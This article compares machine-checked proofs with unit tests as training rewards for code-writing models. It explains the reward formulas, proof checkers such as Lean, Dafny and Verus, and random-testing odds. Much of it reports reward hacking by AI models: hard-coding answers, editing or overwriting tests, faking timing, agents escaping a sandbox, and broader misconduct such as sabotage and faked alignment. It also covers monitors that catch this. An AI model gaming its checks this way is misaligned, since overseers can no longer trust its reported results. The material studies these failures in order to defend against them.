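# Machine-checked proofs as a training reward for code, compared with unit tests

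## What a proof-checked reward is

A proof-checked reward is a training signal for AI models that write computer programs. The model receives it when software called a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof that the program meets a formal specification on every allowed input. The model receives the more common unit-test reward when its program returns the expected output on a fixed list of inputs. Both are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving a score. Software does the scoring in both cases because training produces far more programs than people could read.

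### Learning from an automatic score

A language model first learns to imitate human-written text by adjusting its parameters. In reinforcement learning, the trainer sets a programming task and samples several answers from the model, without giving it an answer to copy. An automatic scorer grades each answer, and the trainer then updates the parameters to make the better answers more likely. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis on training models to write verified programs, Tan (2026) sampled eight answers per task. Tan's first training run, on a model of modest size, called the checker about 200,000 times.

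The method in Tan's thesis builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each answer only with the other answers to the same task. If answer $i$ receives the score $r_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight programs score 1 and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each successful program gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. The update strengthens whatever led to the first two and weakens whatever led to the rest.

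This calculation uses only the score, so the update strengthens a trick that scores 1 exactly as much as a genuine solution that scores 1. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what its designers wanted to measure, as when a program stores the answers to the tests. Replacing the tests with a model trained to judge code does not remove the problem, because such a judge only approximates correctness. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that training against such a judge drifts toward outputs that score well without being correct.

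### Sorting a list, scored two ways

Take a function that receives a list of integers and returns the same integers in increasing order. It is a stock example: *Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on a programming language built around specifications, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. A unit-test reward for it might use three input-output pairs:

- [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3]
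- [5, 5, 1] should give [1, 5, 5]
- the empty list should give the empty list

As a formula, the reward is

$$R_{\text{test}}(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(x_i) = y_i \text{ for } i = 1, 2, 3 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the program the model wrote, $x_i$ is the $i$-th test input, $y_i$ is the output the trainer expects for it, and $C(x_i)$ is the output the program returns.

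The proof-checked reward starts from a statement about all lists, the specification $S$:

$$S(C): \quad \forall \ell \;\; \bigl( \mathrm{Sorted}(C(\ell)) \,\wedge\, \mathrm{Perm}(C(\ell), \ell) \bigr)$$

The symbol $\forall \ell$ means "for every list of integers $\ell$", and $\wedge$ means "and". $\mathrm{Sorted}(m)$ holds when no element of the list $m$ is larger than the one after it. $\mathrm{Perm}(m, \ell)$ holds when $m$ is a permutation of $\ell$, meaning that every integer occurs equally often in both. If $\mathrm{Perm}$ only required the same distinct values, [1, 1, 5] would qualify as a correct sort of [5, 5, 1].

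The reward itself is then

$$R_{\text{proof}}(C, P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } V(S, C, P) = \text{accept} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $P$ is the proof the model submits with its program and $V$ is the checker, which accepts only if it finds that $P$ establishes $S(C)$.

Specifications used in practice look much like this one. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm by the same two conditions, over lists of natural numbers, in Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on generating verified programs, uses the same two conditions in Lean, a similar program. Both conditions are needed. Without the second, a function that always returns the empty list would satisfy the specification, because an empty list counts as sorted.

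The formula also doesn't specify a sorting method. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlgoVeri* that bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy it. Bubble sort is far slower on long lists, so if speed matters, the specification has to include it or it has to be measured separately.

$R_{\text{test}}$ depends on three lists, while $R_{\text{proof}}$ depends on infinitely many. No computer can run the program on infinitely many lists, so the checker examines an argument that the program is correct on all of them. A program can pass the three tests and still be wrong on a fourth list. When the proof-checked reward is mistaken, it is usually because a correct sorting function scores 0 when the model cannot supply a proof that the checker accepts. Zhao and colleagues count such submissions as failures in their benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, which models must implement and prove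 correct.

### Specification, implementation and proof

The formula for $R_{\text{proof}}$ contains three separate objects, and it is easy to run them together because they often sit in one file.

The specification is the formal statement of what the program must guarantee. It usually has two kinds of clause. A precondition states what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition states what must then hold of the output. The general shape is

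$$\forall x \;\; \bigl( \mathrm{Pre}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x, C(x)) \bigr)$$

which reads: for every input $x$, if the precondition holds of $x$, then the postcondition holds of $x$ and the program's output. Sorting needs no precondition, since any list will do. A search function that Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration does have one. It finds where a target value belongs in a list, and it may assume that the list is already in order and has at most 2,147,483,647 elements. The specification leaves the function free to return anything at all on a list that is out of order.

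The implementation is the executable program, the part that a unit test would run.

The proof connects the two, and for a program with a loop its core is usually a set of loop invariants, which are statements that are true before the loop begins and remain true after every pass. One program in *WybeCoder* is a heap sort, which repeatedly moves the largest remaining element to the back of the array. Its invariants state that the back part is already in order, that no element in the front part exceeds any element in the back part, and that the array is still a rearrangement of the original. When the front part is empty, the two sorting conditions follow. These lines are there for the checker and have no effect when the program runs.

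In the typical training set-up, the task includes a specification, and the model writes the implementation and the proof. Ma and colleagues replace the body of the program with a placeholder and require the model to return the specification unchanged. Tan's tasks consist of a description in English, a formal specification and an empty function to fill in. Ma and colleagues also train on an easier task, in which the model receives a correct implementation and writes only the missing proof annotations, such as invariants and intermediate assertions. In *Re:Form* (2025), the model writes the specification for existing code, so it chooses what has to be proved. Part of its reward depends on whether the code and the specification agree.

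Even with a frozen specification, an accepted proof shows only that the program satisfies the specification in the file, which Tan writes as $\varphi_{\text{given}}$. A proof checker cannot establish whether $\varphi_{\text{given}}$ matches what the task's author had in mind, $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$, because that is a question about human intentions.

### Two families of checker

Every tool that implements $V$ reduces the question of whether a program meets its specification to one or more proof obligations, which are logical conditions that must all hold before the program counts as verified. The tools differ in who or what proves the obligations and in how much software must be correct for the verdict to be correct.

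Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq leave most of the proving to the user, who may be a person or a model. The user normally works with tactics, which are short commands such as "split this into two cases" or "apply that lemma". The tactics build a proof term, a complete formal object that records every step, and a small component called the kernel checks that term. In Rocq's core language, a theorem is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type. The kernel is a type checker, so it checks a proof by verifying that the term has the theorem's type.

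This division of work follows the de Bruijn criterion, a design rule that the code users must trust should be small and clearly separate from everything else. A tactic may be large and buggy, but the kernel should reject any faulty term it builds. Lean's reference manual likewise states that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, the property that the checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean is a big piece of code but that trusting a result requires trusting only the kernel. Users can also export a proof and run it through separately written checkers.

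The code one has to trust is small only in relative terms. Dvořák (2025), in *Trusted codebase size*, asked on the Lean community's forum how many lines it comes to. The mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 for Lean's own kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for outside checkers, but warned that some of this might be wrong.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to show what it is meant to show. It is always somewhat larger than the kernel. Lean's manual describes a strict procedure for checking proofs from untrusted authors and lists several assumptions that remain even then. The logic must be sound, and the kernel must implement it correctly. The tool that runs the comparison and the sandbox that isolates the submission must both work. The theorem statement must also express what its author meant, which is the specification problem.

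Automated verifiers such as Dafny and Verus do much more of the proving. Dafny is a programming language with built-in support for specifications, and Verus adds specifications to Rust programs. The user writes the program, the specification and some annotations. The verifier turns these into proof obligations and passes them to a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for values that make a set of logical and arithmetic conditions true together. Verus uses a solver called Z3.

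Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, which presents a smaller solver built for this job, work through an example. A Verus function goes through a list of integers and keeps a running upper bound. Its postcondition states that the final bound is at least as large as every element. The programmer adds an invariant: at the start of each pass, the bound is at least as large as every element seen so far. Verus derives three obligations from this:

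1. The invariant holds when the loop begins.
2. Each pass of the loop preserves it.
3. When the loop ends, the invariant implies the postcondition.

Verus sends each obligation to the solver in negated form. To check that a pass preserves the invariant, Verus assumes that the invariant holds before position $i$, defines the new bound as the larger of the old bound and element $i$, and adds the negated claim that some element up to and including position $i$ exceeds the new bound. If the solver can show that no values satisfy all of this at once, the obligation is proved. No values do here, because the invariant prevents any element before position $i$ from exceeding the old bound, and element $i$ cannot exceed the new bound by definition. A simplified version of the query fits on half a page, but the real one is about 6,000 lines long because Verus includes many standard facts about lists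 and other structures.

The user never has to write that argument out, but the trusted base is large. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, the other main solver in program verification, excluding comments, blank lines and tests. Verification tools rely on these solvers, although researchers have found bugs in them. A solver can be built to write out its reasoning for a separate program to check, as Sundance does, but Dafny and Verus have no comparable kernel that every accepted proof must pass through. The trusted base also includes the software around the solver. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, 2025) reports that nobody had proved Dafny's verifier or its compiler correct, and that soundness bugs had been found in both.

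The families overlap somewhat. Slides from Lean (2026) describe generators that turn code and specifications into proof obligations inside Lean, including Aeneas, which translates Rust programs. They also describe a tactic, inspired by SMT solvers, that finds proofs automatically and produces an ordinary proof term for the kernel to check. This gives some of the convenience of an automated verifier without adding a solver to the trusted base.

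For now, proof automation makes a large difference to how often a model earns any reward. Zhao and colleagues gave models the same 77 algorithms, with matching specifications, in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini-3 Flash, a Google model from December 2025, produced verified solutions that also used the requested algorithm for 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex were 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in each of the other two. Newer models have overtaken both, so the absolute rates are dated. Dafny's lead over Lean is still a plausible reason for trainers to start with Dafny, since a model that almost never succeeds learns very little from reinforcement learning.

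Much of the evidence on proof-checked rewards for code comes from automated verifiers. Tan's training runs and *Re:Form* both use Dafny. Ma and colleagues train on Dafny and on Nagini, a verifier for Python, and use Verus only for testing. Lean is the usual checker in mathematical theorem proving, where systems such as DeepSeek-Prover learn from whether it accepts their proofs. For code, Tan points to one clear exception, Goedel-Code-Prover, which trains an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards from Lean. Tan's thesis also uses Lean, but to guide proof search by a model whose parameters stay fixed. Most of the measured results for code therefore depend on a large solver being correct, and they do not automatically have the assurance that a small kernel provides.

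## How models game unit-test rewards

A unit-test reward depends only on whether the tests report success, and a model can make them do so without solving the task. The known tricks fall into three kinds. A program can work only on the inputs that the tests use, for instance by storing the expected answers. It can interfere with the tests or the software that scores them. It can also leave out a requirement that no test covers.

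A program could game the sorting function's three tests in all of these ways. It could store the three expected lists and return whichever one matches the input. It could change how the programming language compares lists, so that every comparison with an expected output succeeds. If the trainer also wants the function to leave the caller's original list intact, a program that overwrites that list still earns the full reward, because none of the three tests checks it afterwards.

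### A documented case of each

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents revised their designs over many rounds to raise the measured speed. One workload was a recording of real traffic at Meta, in which the keys happened to be closely packed whole numbers. An agent's design used each key directly as a position in the storage table, without the hash function that normally spreads arbitrary keys across it. This was fast and correct on the recording, but with text keys or widely spaced numbers, different keys would have mapped to the same position and the store would have silently returned wrong data.

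Some models have reportedly interfered with the scorer itself. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a developer's crude example, a complaint that a coding assistant had deleted a test file. It also mentions a subtler case found by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Models such as OpenAI's o3 had replaced the function that reads the clock, which misled the scoring software. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a much more serious incident from July 2026, in which agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and compromised production systems in an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

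The dropped requirement comes from another of Liu and colleagues' databases. Its measured throughput jumped roughly sixfold after about twelve rounds without progress. The standard YCSB benchmark used to test it computes each value from the key and a small seed by a fixed rule. The agent's new design stored only the 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read. The recomputed values matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness tests passed, and without the full values the whole workload fitted in memory. One of the people checking the results thought the jump looked too good and found the cause by reading through the code.

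The story has since spread in a shorter form. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) reports a conference talk in which the agent "had stopped storing data". The agent did stop storing the values, but it kept the seeds.

Krentsel and colleagues, largely the same team, later attributed the failure to the lack of a written requirement that the store keep arbitrary values, and to a benchmark that supplied only predictable ones. The first explanation is debatable, because the sample specification that Liu and colleagues publish requires a read to return the last value written. The seed trick breaks that rule for any value the benchmark's formula would not produce, but no test wrote such a value. The agent was optimising its code against a score within one run, and its parameters stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning would also have strengthened its tendency to exploit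 the benchmark.

### How often models cheat

On an ordinary benchmark, a passing result doesn't show whether a model solved the task or cheated. Zhong and colleagues therefore built tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. They took tasks from two established benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written description. "One-off" tasks change a single expected output, for example from the correct count of 2 to 3. "Conflicting" tasks keep the original test and add a second one that contradicts it. The researchers instructed agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that looked wrong.

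GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real bug fixes in projects with many files. On short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models also wrote special cases for the tested inputs, redefined what "equal" means, or counted how often a function had run and changed its output accordingly.

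GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench puzzles when the prompt was loosely worded, and on 1% when it was strict. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change in the prompt only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%. When GPT-5 could end a SWE-bench task by flagging it for a human, it cheated on 9%. These rates are for 2025 models on tasks that no honest program can pass. They show how readily a model cheats when it is stuck, which is common early in training on hard problems.

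Models can game tests even when the tests are correct. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a general rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applied the rule to the same trains and checked the results against the labels, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, they renamed every train and car and checked each answer again, so that a list of names would fail but a general rule would still pass.

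The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, repeatedly submitted such lists. GPT-5 sometimes wrote the list in the form of a rule, which made it harder to spot. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained this way, never submitted one. Shortcuts increased with more computation. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. They also increased with task difficulty, from 40 across all models in the ten easiest levels to 458 in the ten hardest.

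Those models differ in many ways besides their training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Helff and colleagues ran a more convincing, controlled experiment. They trained two copies of the same base model in the same way, except that one was rewarded for passing the original check and the other for passing the check with renamed trains. The first copy increasingly learned to give answers that passed only the original check, while the second did not. The tasks are logic puzzles from a single benchmark, but the verifier has the same flaw as a test suite whose inputs the model can see.

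Newer models still take shortcuts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 Max came from looking up the existing fix. After Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus could apparently have solved many of the tasks it looked up, because failing all of them would have lowered its score by about 55 points instead of 14.

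### Learning to overwrite the tests

Thaman (2026) found shortcuts on multi-step tasks in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling model with additional reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* shows this kind of change as it happens, in a smaller experiment. In its coding environment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, can overwrite the tests that score it. The scorer calls a function named `run_tests()`, and a flaw lets the submitted program supply its own version. The prompt names the function but doesn't mention the flaw.

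Before training, 0.09% of the model's answers exploited the flaw or tried to. In every run, the model discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of the answers on the evaluation problems passed only the model's own replacement tests. Another 14% were correct programs that replaced the tests anyway. Models trained on the same problems without the flaw almost never did this, so the model learned the behaviour from the flawed reward.

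The experiments then compared remedies. In most of the remedies, a monitor flagged suspected hacks, and the trainer either penalised the flagged answers or left them out of the update.

- With a perfect monitor, penalties held hacking at about zero and exclusion held it at 0.9%.
- With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, hacking under penalties averaged 15%, because one run escaped control.
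- A probe that reads the model's internal activations was right only about 80% of the time, yet penalties based on it prevented hacking altogether.
- A language model acting as judge was right about half the time during training. When the trainer excluded the answers it flagged, two of three runs still ended in hacking.

The perfect monitor is mainly a reference point, because it needs a protected copy of the real tests, and a trainer who has that copy could simply score code with those tests. The probe result is more useful in practice, though it comes from a few runs of one small model.

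A model can also learn to hack rewards before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* reports that a model picked up reward hacking when 1% of its fine-tuning examples contained it, and that later reinforcement learning amplified the behavior. This matters when the starting model has been trained on another model's answers.

### From test gaming to other misconduct

In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can cause harm beyond bad code. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Anthropic's models learned about certain hacks, either from the prompt or from specially written documents, and then trained in Anthropic's own coding environments, where the hacks worked. The models that took up hacking also cooperated with malicious actors, sabotaged safety research and pretended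 to share their developers' aims in unrelated evaluations. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broad misconduct emergent misalignment.

The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's tests was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still hacks, but the hacking no longer spreads to other behaviour, presumably because the model no longer learns to see itself as breaking rules.

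Outside attempts to reproduce the finding have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. When the prompt described the hacks, all four learned to use them, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent, and average misalignment rates were only about 4% to 6% in the worst of these runs. The highest single figure was 71%, the rate at which a small Olmo model framed a colleague for a violation in a scenario that allowed it. That model had learned about the hacks from documents and also had them described in its prompt.

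In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which it could pass by quitting before the checks ran or by hard-coding the answers. Misconduct rose as the model learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misconduct close to the level in models that did not hack, although Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from it. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, and after training it behaved worse than models that had not received the documents.

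Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, trained on a more varied set of hackable coding tasks and without any synthetic documents, learned to hack frequently but showed almost no broader misconduct. Learning to hack can therefore lead to broader misconduct but is far from certain to, and the outcome seems to depend on the model and on how it comes to know about the hacks. For someone choosing a reward, this is a reason to treat a gameable test suite as a possible cause of misconduct as well as of wasted computation.

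### Stronger test suites

Benchmark designers have dealt with weak test suites for years, mostly by adding more tests. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues recount this history in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*.

| Original benchmark | Later effort | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, single functions | HumanEval+, many more tests | Roughly a third of previously passing solutions failed |
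| SWE-bench, real bug fixes | SWE-Bench+, an audit of accepted fixes | 55.36% of the audited fixes looked suspicious |
| SWE-bench | UTBoost, tests written by a language model | 92 accepted fixes were wrong, and scores had been 6 to 7 points too high |

The table leaves out SWE-bench Verified, the best-known of the successors, because it has no comparable share of overturned passes. It screened tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests but did not re-test solutions.

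The figures in the table are second-hand and measure different things. A suspicious fix may still be correct, and most wrong solutions that pass are probably errors rather than attempts to game the tests. This distinction matters little for a training reward, because the update uses only the score.

Amrollahi and colleagues see a cycle in this history, in which models master a benchmark, someone finds a new kind of bug among the passing solutions, and designers add tests that catch it. They argue that this cycle can never guarantee correctness in general, because each new suite is still a finite list of tests. However, their own experiment gives some support to relying on tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote 382 programs that passed the tests in two collections of Lean tasks, then tried to prove each program right or wrong. The models proved 66 correct and none wrong, and could not settle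 the other 316. Either the tests were good enough for these small functions or the models failed to find the counterexamples.

### Hidden, varied and generated tests

Defenders of testing have a fair objection that much of this gaming exploits poor practice. The model could see the tests, edit them or predict their data, and a careful trainer would prevent all three. The evidence gives this objection considerable support.

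Hiding the tests is the simplest measure against cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the altered tests, cheating fell to nearly zero. This was inevitable because an agent can hardly guess which wrong answer a hidden test requires, so the result is little evidence about hidden tests that are correct but incomplete. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because agents use tests legitimately to find their own errors. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write special cases to pass them.

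Hidden tests expose programs that fit only the visible examples. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports on a study in which models had to build their own agents. Systems that scored above 90 on the visible examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set up programming problems that agents could pass by hard-coding answers or editing the test files, and saw explicit hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model that judged the code caught the clear cases well, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Honest mistakes also fail held-out tests, which is a problem for measuring dishonesty but not for assigning a reward, since both mistakes and cheats should get 0.

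Varying the tests has the best experimental support. Helff and colleagues varied their test by renaming the trains, which removed the shortcut that the fixed test had produced during training. Liu and colleagues recommend similar repairs for their databases, such as filling the values with unpredictable random data and shuffling the keys with a seed that the agent cannot see. Each of these repairs blocks a trick that someone had already discovered.

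Liu and colleagues added an auditor, a language model that periodically reads the new code, looks for hacks that nobody has noticed yet and writes tests against them. With the auditor and other additions, the system produced databases that passed every test for all 18 specifications. Claude Code on its own, with the same underlying model and number of rounds, cheated on several. In one case it cut values down to a fixed size, and in another it postponed work until the timed part of the test was over. The comparison doesn't isolate the auditor's contribution, and the tests covered only what people and the auditor had thought of. Liu and colleagues say that passing the tests does not prove a database is ready for use.

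In property-based testing, the tester writes a general property and a tool checks it on many randomly generated inputs. For sorting, the property would be the same two conditions as in the formal specification. There is no list of expected answers to memorise. In the database case, a test that wrote random values and read them back would have exposed the missing data at once.

Direct evidence on property-based tests as a training reward is scarce. Luu's *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* compares 26 instructions to coding agents that implement a compression format, including "use property-based testing", "use Lean 4" and "use Verus". It measures whether naming a technique leads to better programs, not whether a reward built on the technique resists gaming. Luu guessed in advance, with 52% confidence, that formal methods would not do better than the rest.

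None of these measures protects the scorer. A program that can replace the testing function can also replace one that uses random inputs, so the tests have to run where the submitted code cannot access them. With that isolation, a property-based test of the sorting function checks the same statement that a proof would have to establish, but only on the lists it generates. It can therefore miss a bug that appears on very few lists.

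## Why a proof for every input is harder to fake

A proof also covers the rare inputs that a random test generator is likely to miss. The argument that this makes the reward harder to game has four steps:

1. The programs that pass a finite test suite include every correct program and many wrong ones.
2. Random tests remove wrong programs slowly when their bugs are rare.
3. Training is worse than random sampling, because a model can learn the tests and pass them all with a program that fails almost everywhere else.
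4. A proof has to cover every allowed input, so a program that works only on the tested inputs leaves an obligation that the model cannot prove.

### Wrong programs that pass

If the expected outputs are right, every correct sorting function passes the three tests from the first section, but so does any program that sorts those three lists and returns nonsense for all others. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore call test-passing code a strict superset of correct code, and they see a risk that models trained on test results learn to write code that merely passes the tests. More tests rule out more incorrect programs, but only a suite that covers every input would rule out all of them. Even a function that takes a single 64-bit integer has about 18 quintillion possible inputs.

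Counting programs this way exaggerates the danger, since no programmer would write most of the wrong ones. The practical risk depends on how often a plausible program passes the tests but is still wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues give the well-known example of binary search in Java's standard library, which found the middle of a range by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. On very large arrays, the sum exceeded the largest number an integer variable could hold, so the result was wrong. The bug went unnoticed for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough array.

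### How many random tests it takes

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, weighted by how often the test generator produces them. One random test misses the bug with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so $k$ independent tests all miss it with probability

$$P(\text{pass all } k \text{ tests}) = (1-\varepsilon)^k$$

For a bug that affects one input in 10,000, so that $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this gives:

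| Random tests | Chance that the bug survives |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 30,000 | just under 0.05 |

If a bug affects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, about $3/\varepsilon$ random tests bring the chance of missing it below 5%, because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. A bug that affects one input in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 tests, which may take only seconds for a small function, so a careful trainer can catch it. A bug that affects one input in a billion would need about three billion tests for every program the model submits.

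A bug that the tests miss affects what the model learns. If 10% of a model's programs are correct and the other 90% have the one-in-10,000 bug, then about 81% of all the programs are buggy but still pass 1,000 random tests, so roughly 89% of the rewarded programs are wrong. The reward also only slightly favors correct programs, since a correct program always scores 1 and a buggy one scores 0.905 on average.

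The formula can make testing look weaker or stronger than it is. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not describe all test suites, because a tester who knows where bugs tend to occur can target those places. For sorting, the tester might try repeated values, lists of length one and the largest possible integers. But $\varepsilon$ also depends on the generator. If the generator never produces an enormous array, $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero for the Java bug and no number of tests will find it.

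### Why training is worse than random sampling

The formula assumes that the tests are independent of the program. Training on a fixed suite breaks this assumption, because every update reinforces whatever passed those tests. A model that has learned the three sorting tests can write a program that looks up the three answers in a table. This program passes every time, even though it fails on nearly every other list, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and under the formula its chance of passing would be near zero.

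If the trainer draws new tests for every submission, the model can no longer memorise the answers, but it can still learn patterns in how the tests are generated. For example, if the generator only makes lists with fewer than 100 elements, a program that returns longer lists unsorted earns the full reward however many tests the trainer runs. The database agent that used keys directly as storage positions exploited the same kind of regularity, since the keys in the recorded traffic happened to be closely packed numbers.

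Tests miss an ordinary bug by accident, but reinforcement learning samples many programs and reinforces those that pass, including the ones that pass because of a gap in the tests. The survival formula therefore understates the risk from any weakness in the tests that the model can discover and reuse.

### What a lookup table leaves unproved

Consider a program that returns [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], returns [1, 5, 5] for [5, 5, 1], and returns the empty list for everything else. It passes all three sorting tests. To earn the proof-checked reward, the model must also prove the specification $S(C)$ from the first section, and the proof has to deal with each branch of the program:

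- For [3, 1, 2], the model must prove that [1, 2, 3] is in order and is a permutation of the input. A short calculation does this.
- For [5, 5, 1], a similar calculation works.
- For every other list $\ell$, the model must prove that the empty list is in order and is a permutation of $\ell$.

The final obligation is false. The list [7] is a counterexample, because the empty list does not contain a 7. The model could change the default branch to return the input unchanged, which makes the permutation condition trivially true. But then it would have to prove that every other list is already in order, and [2, 1] is not. Only a default branch that sorts can satisfy both conditions. The checker would then accept the program even if it kept the table, because the program would be correct.

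A sound checker accepts no proof of a false statement, so the lookup table scores 0 whatever proof the model submits with it. Dafny and Verus send the same proof obligation to a solver, which may find a counterexample such as [7] or stop without an answer. The program scores 0 in either case.

Amrollahi and colleagues show the same effect on real code. A function in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, was supposed to generate derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original position. The faulty version compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. The two comparisons agree if the list is already sorted, and the code passed the project's tests. The researchers wrote a one-line specification covering all lists and proved that the faulty code violates it. Their counterexample uses [1, 0] as both the list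 and the candidate. No element has moved, but both positions differ from the sorted copy [0, 1], so the code accepts the candidate.

They did this for six known bugs in three Python projects, choosing the clearest examples from about twenty attempts. Already knowing what had gone wrong helped them write the specifications. A single test with an unsorted list would also have caught the SymPy bug, but to write the specification, someone only has to state what a derangement is, without guessing which lists will cause trouble.

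### Checking a proof without deciding correctness

Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is correct, so it may seem odd that software can certify correctness at all. The theorem states that any property of what programs do is undecidable if some programs have it and others do not.

No algorithm can always tell whether a function sorts correctly. For any program $M$, we can build a function that receives a list, runs $M$, ignores the result and then sorts the list properly. This function is correct exactly when $M$ eventually stops, because otherwise it never returns an answer. An algorithm that could always recognise a correct sorting function could therefore tell whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this.

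A proof checker solves an easier problem than finding a proof, because the model supplies the proof along with the program. Barendregt and Wiedijk note in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that provability is undecidable, but whether something is a proof of a given statement is decidable. A complete formal proof is finite, and the checker only has to confirm that each step follows one of a small number of rules.

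In the case of the constructed sorting function, if $M$ stops after twelve steps, the model can include those steps in its proof and earn the reward. If the model cannot establish whether $M$ stops, it has no proof to submit and scores 0, even if the function is correct. For ordinary recursive programs, Lean usually accepts a proof that some quantity gets smaller with every call. In a sorting function, this might be the number of elements left to sort. Such a proof shows that one program stops, without requiring a general method for all programs.

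Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this arrangement to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and another checks it. The search for the certificate can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, as long as the checker is reliable. This suits reinforcement learning well, because a model produces mostly bad proofs early in training, and these don't make the reward less accurate.

With Dafny and Verus, the solver has to search for much of the proof. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the trainer can count the solver's failure to reach an answer as a rejection.

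### Why a small kernel matters

All of this depends on the checker being sound, and the checker is a program that can have bugs. Appel, Michael and colleagues warn in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003) that such a bug can be a security hole in the larger system. They worked on proof-carrying code, in which a computer receives a program from an untrusted source together with a proof that it is safe to run. Someone training a model is in much the same position, since the model supplies both the program and the proof.

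Designers of proof assistants have two main ways to limit how much code they must trust. One is the de Bruijn criterion, described in the first section, which requires storing the complete proof so that a separate checker can examine it.

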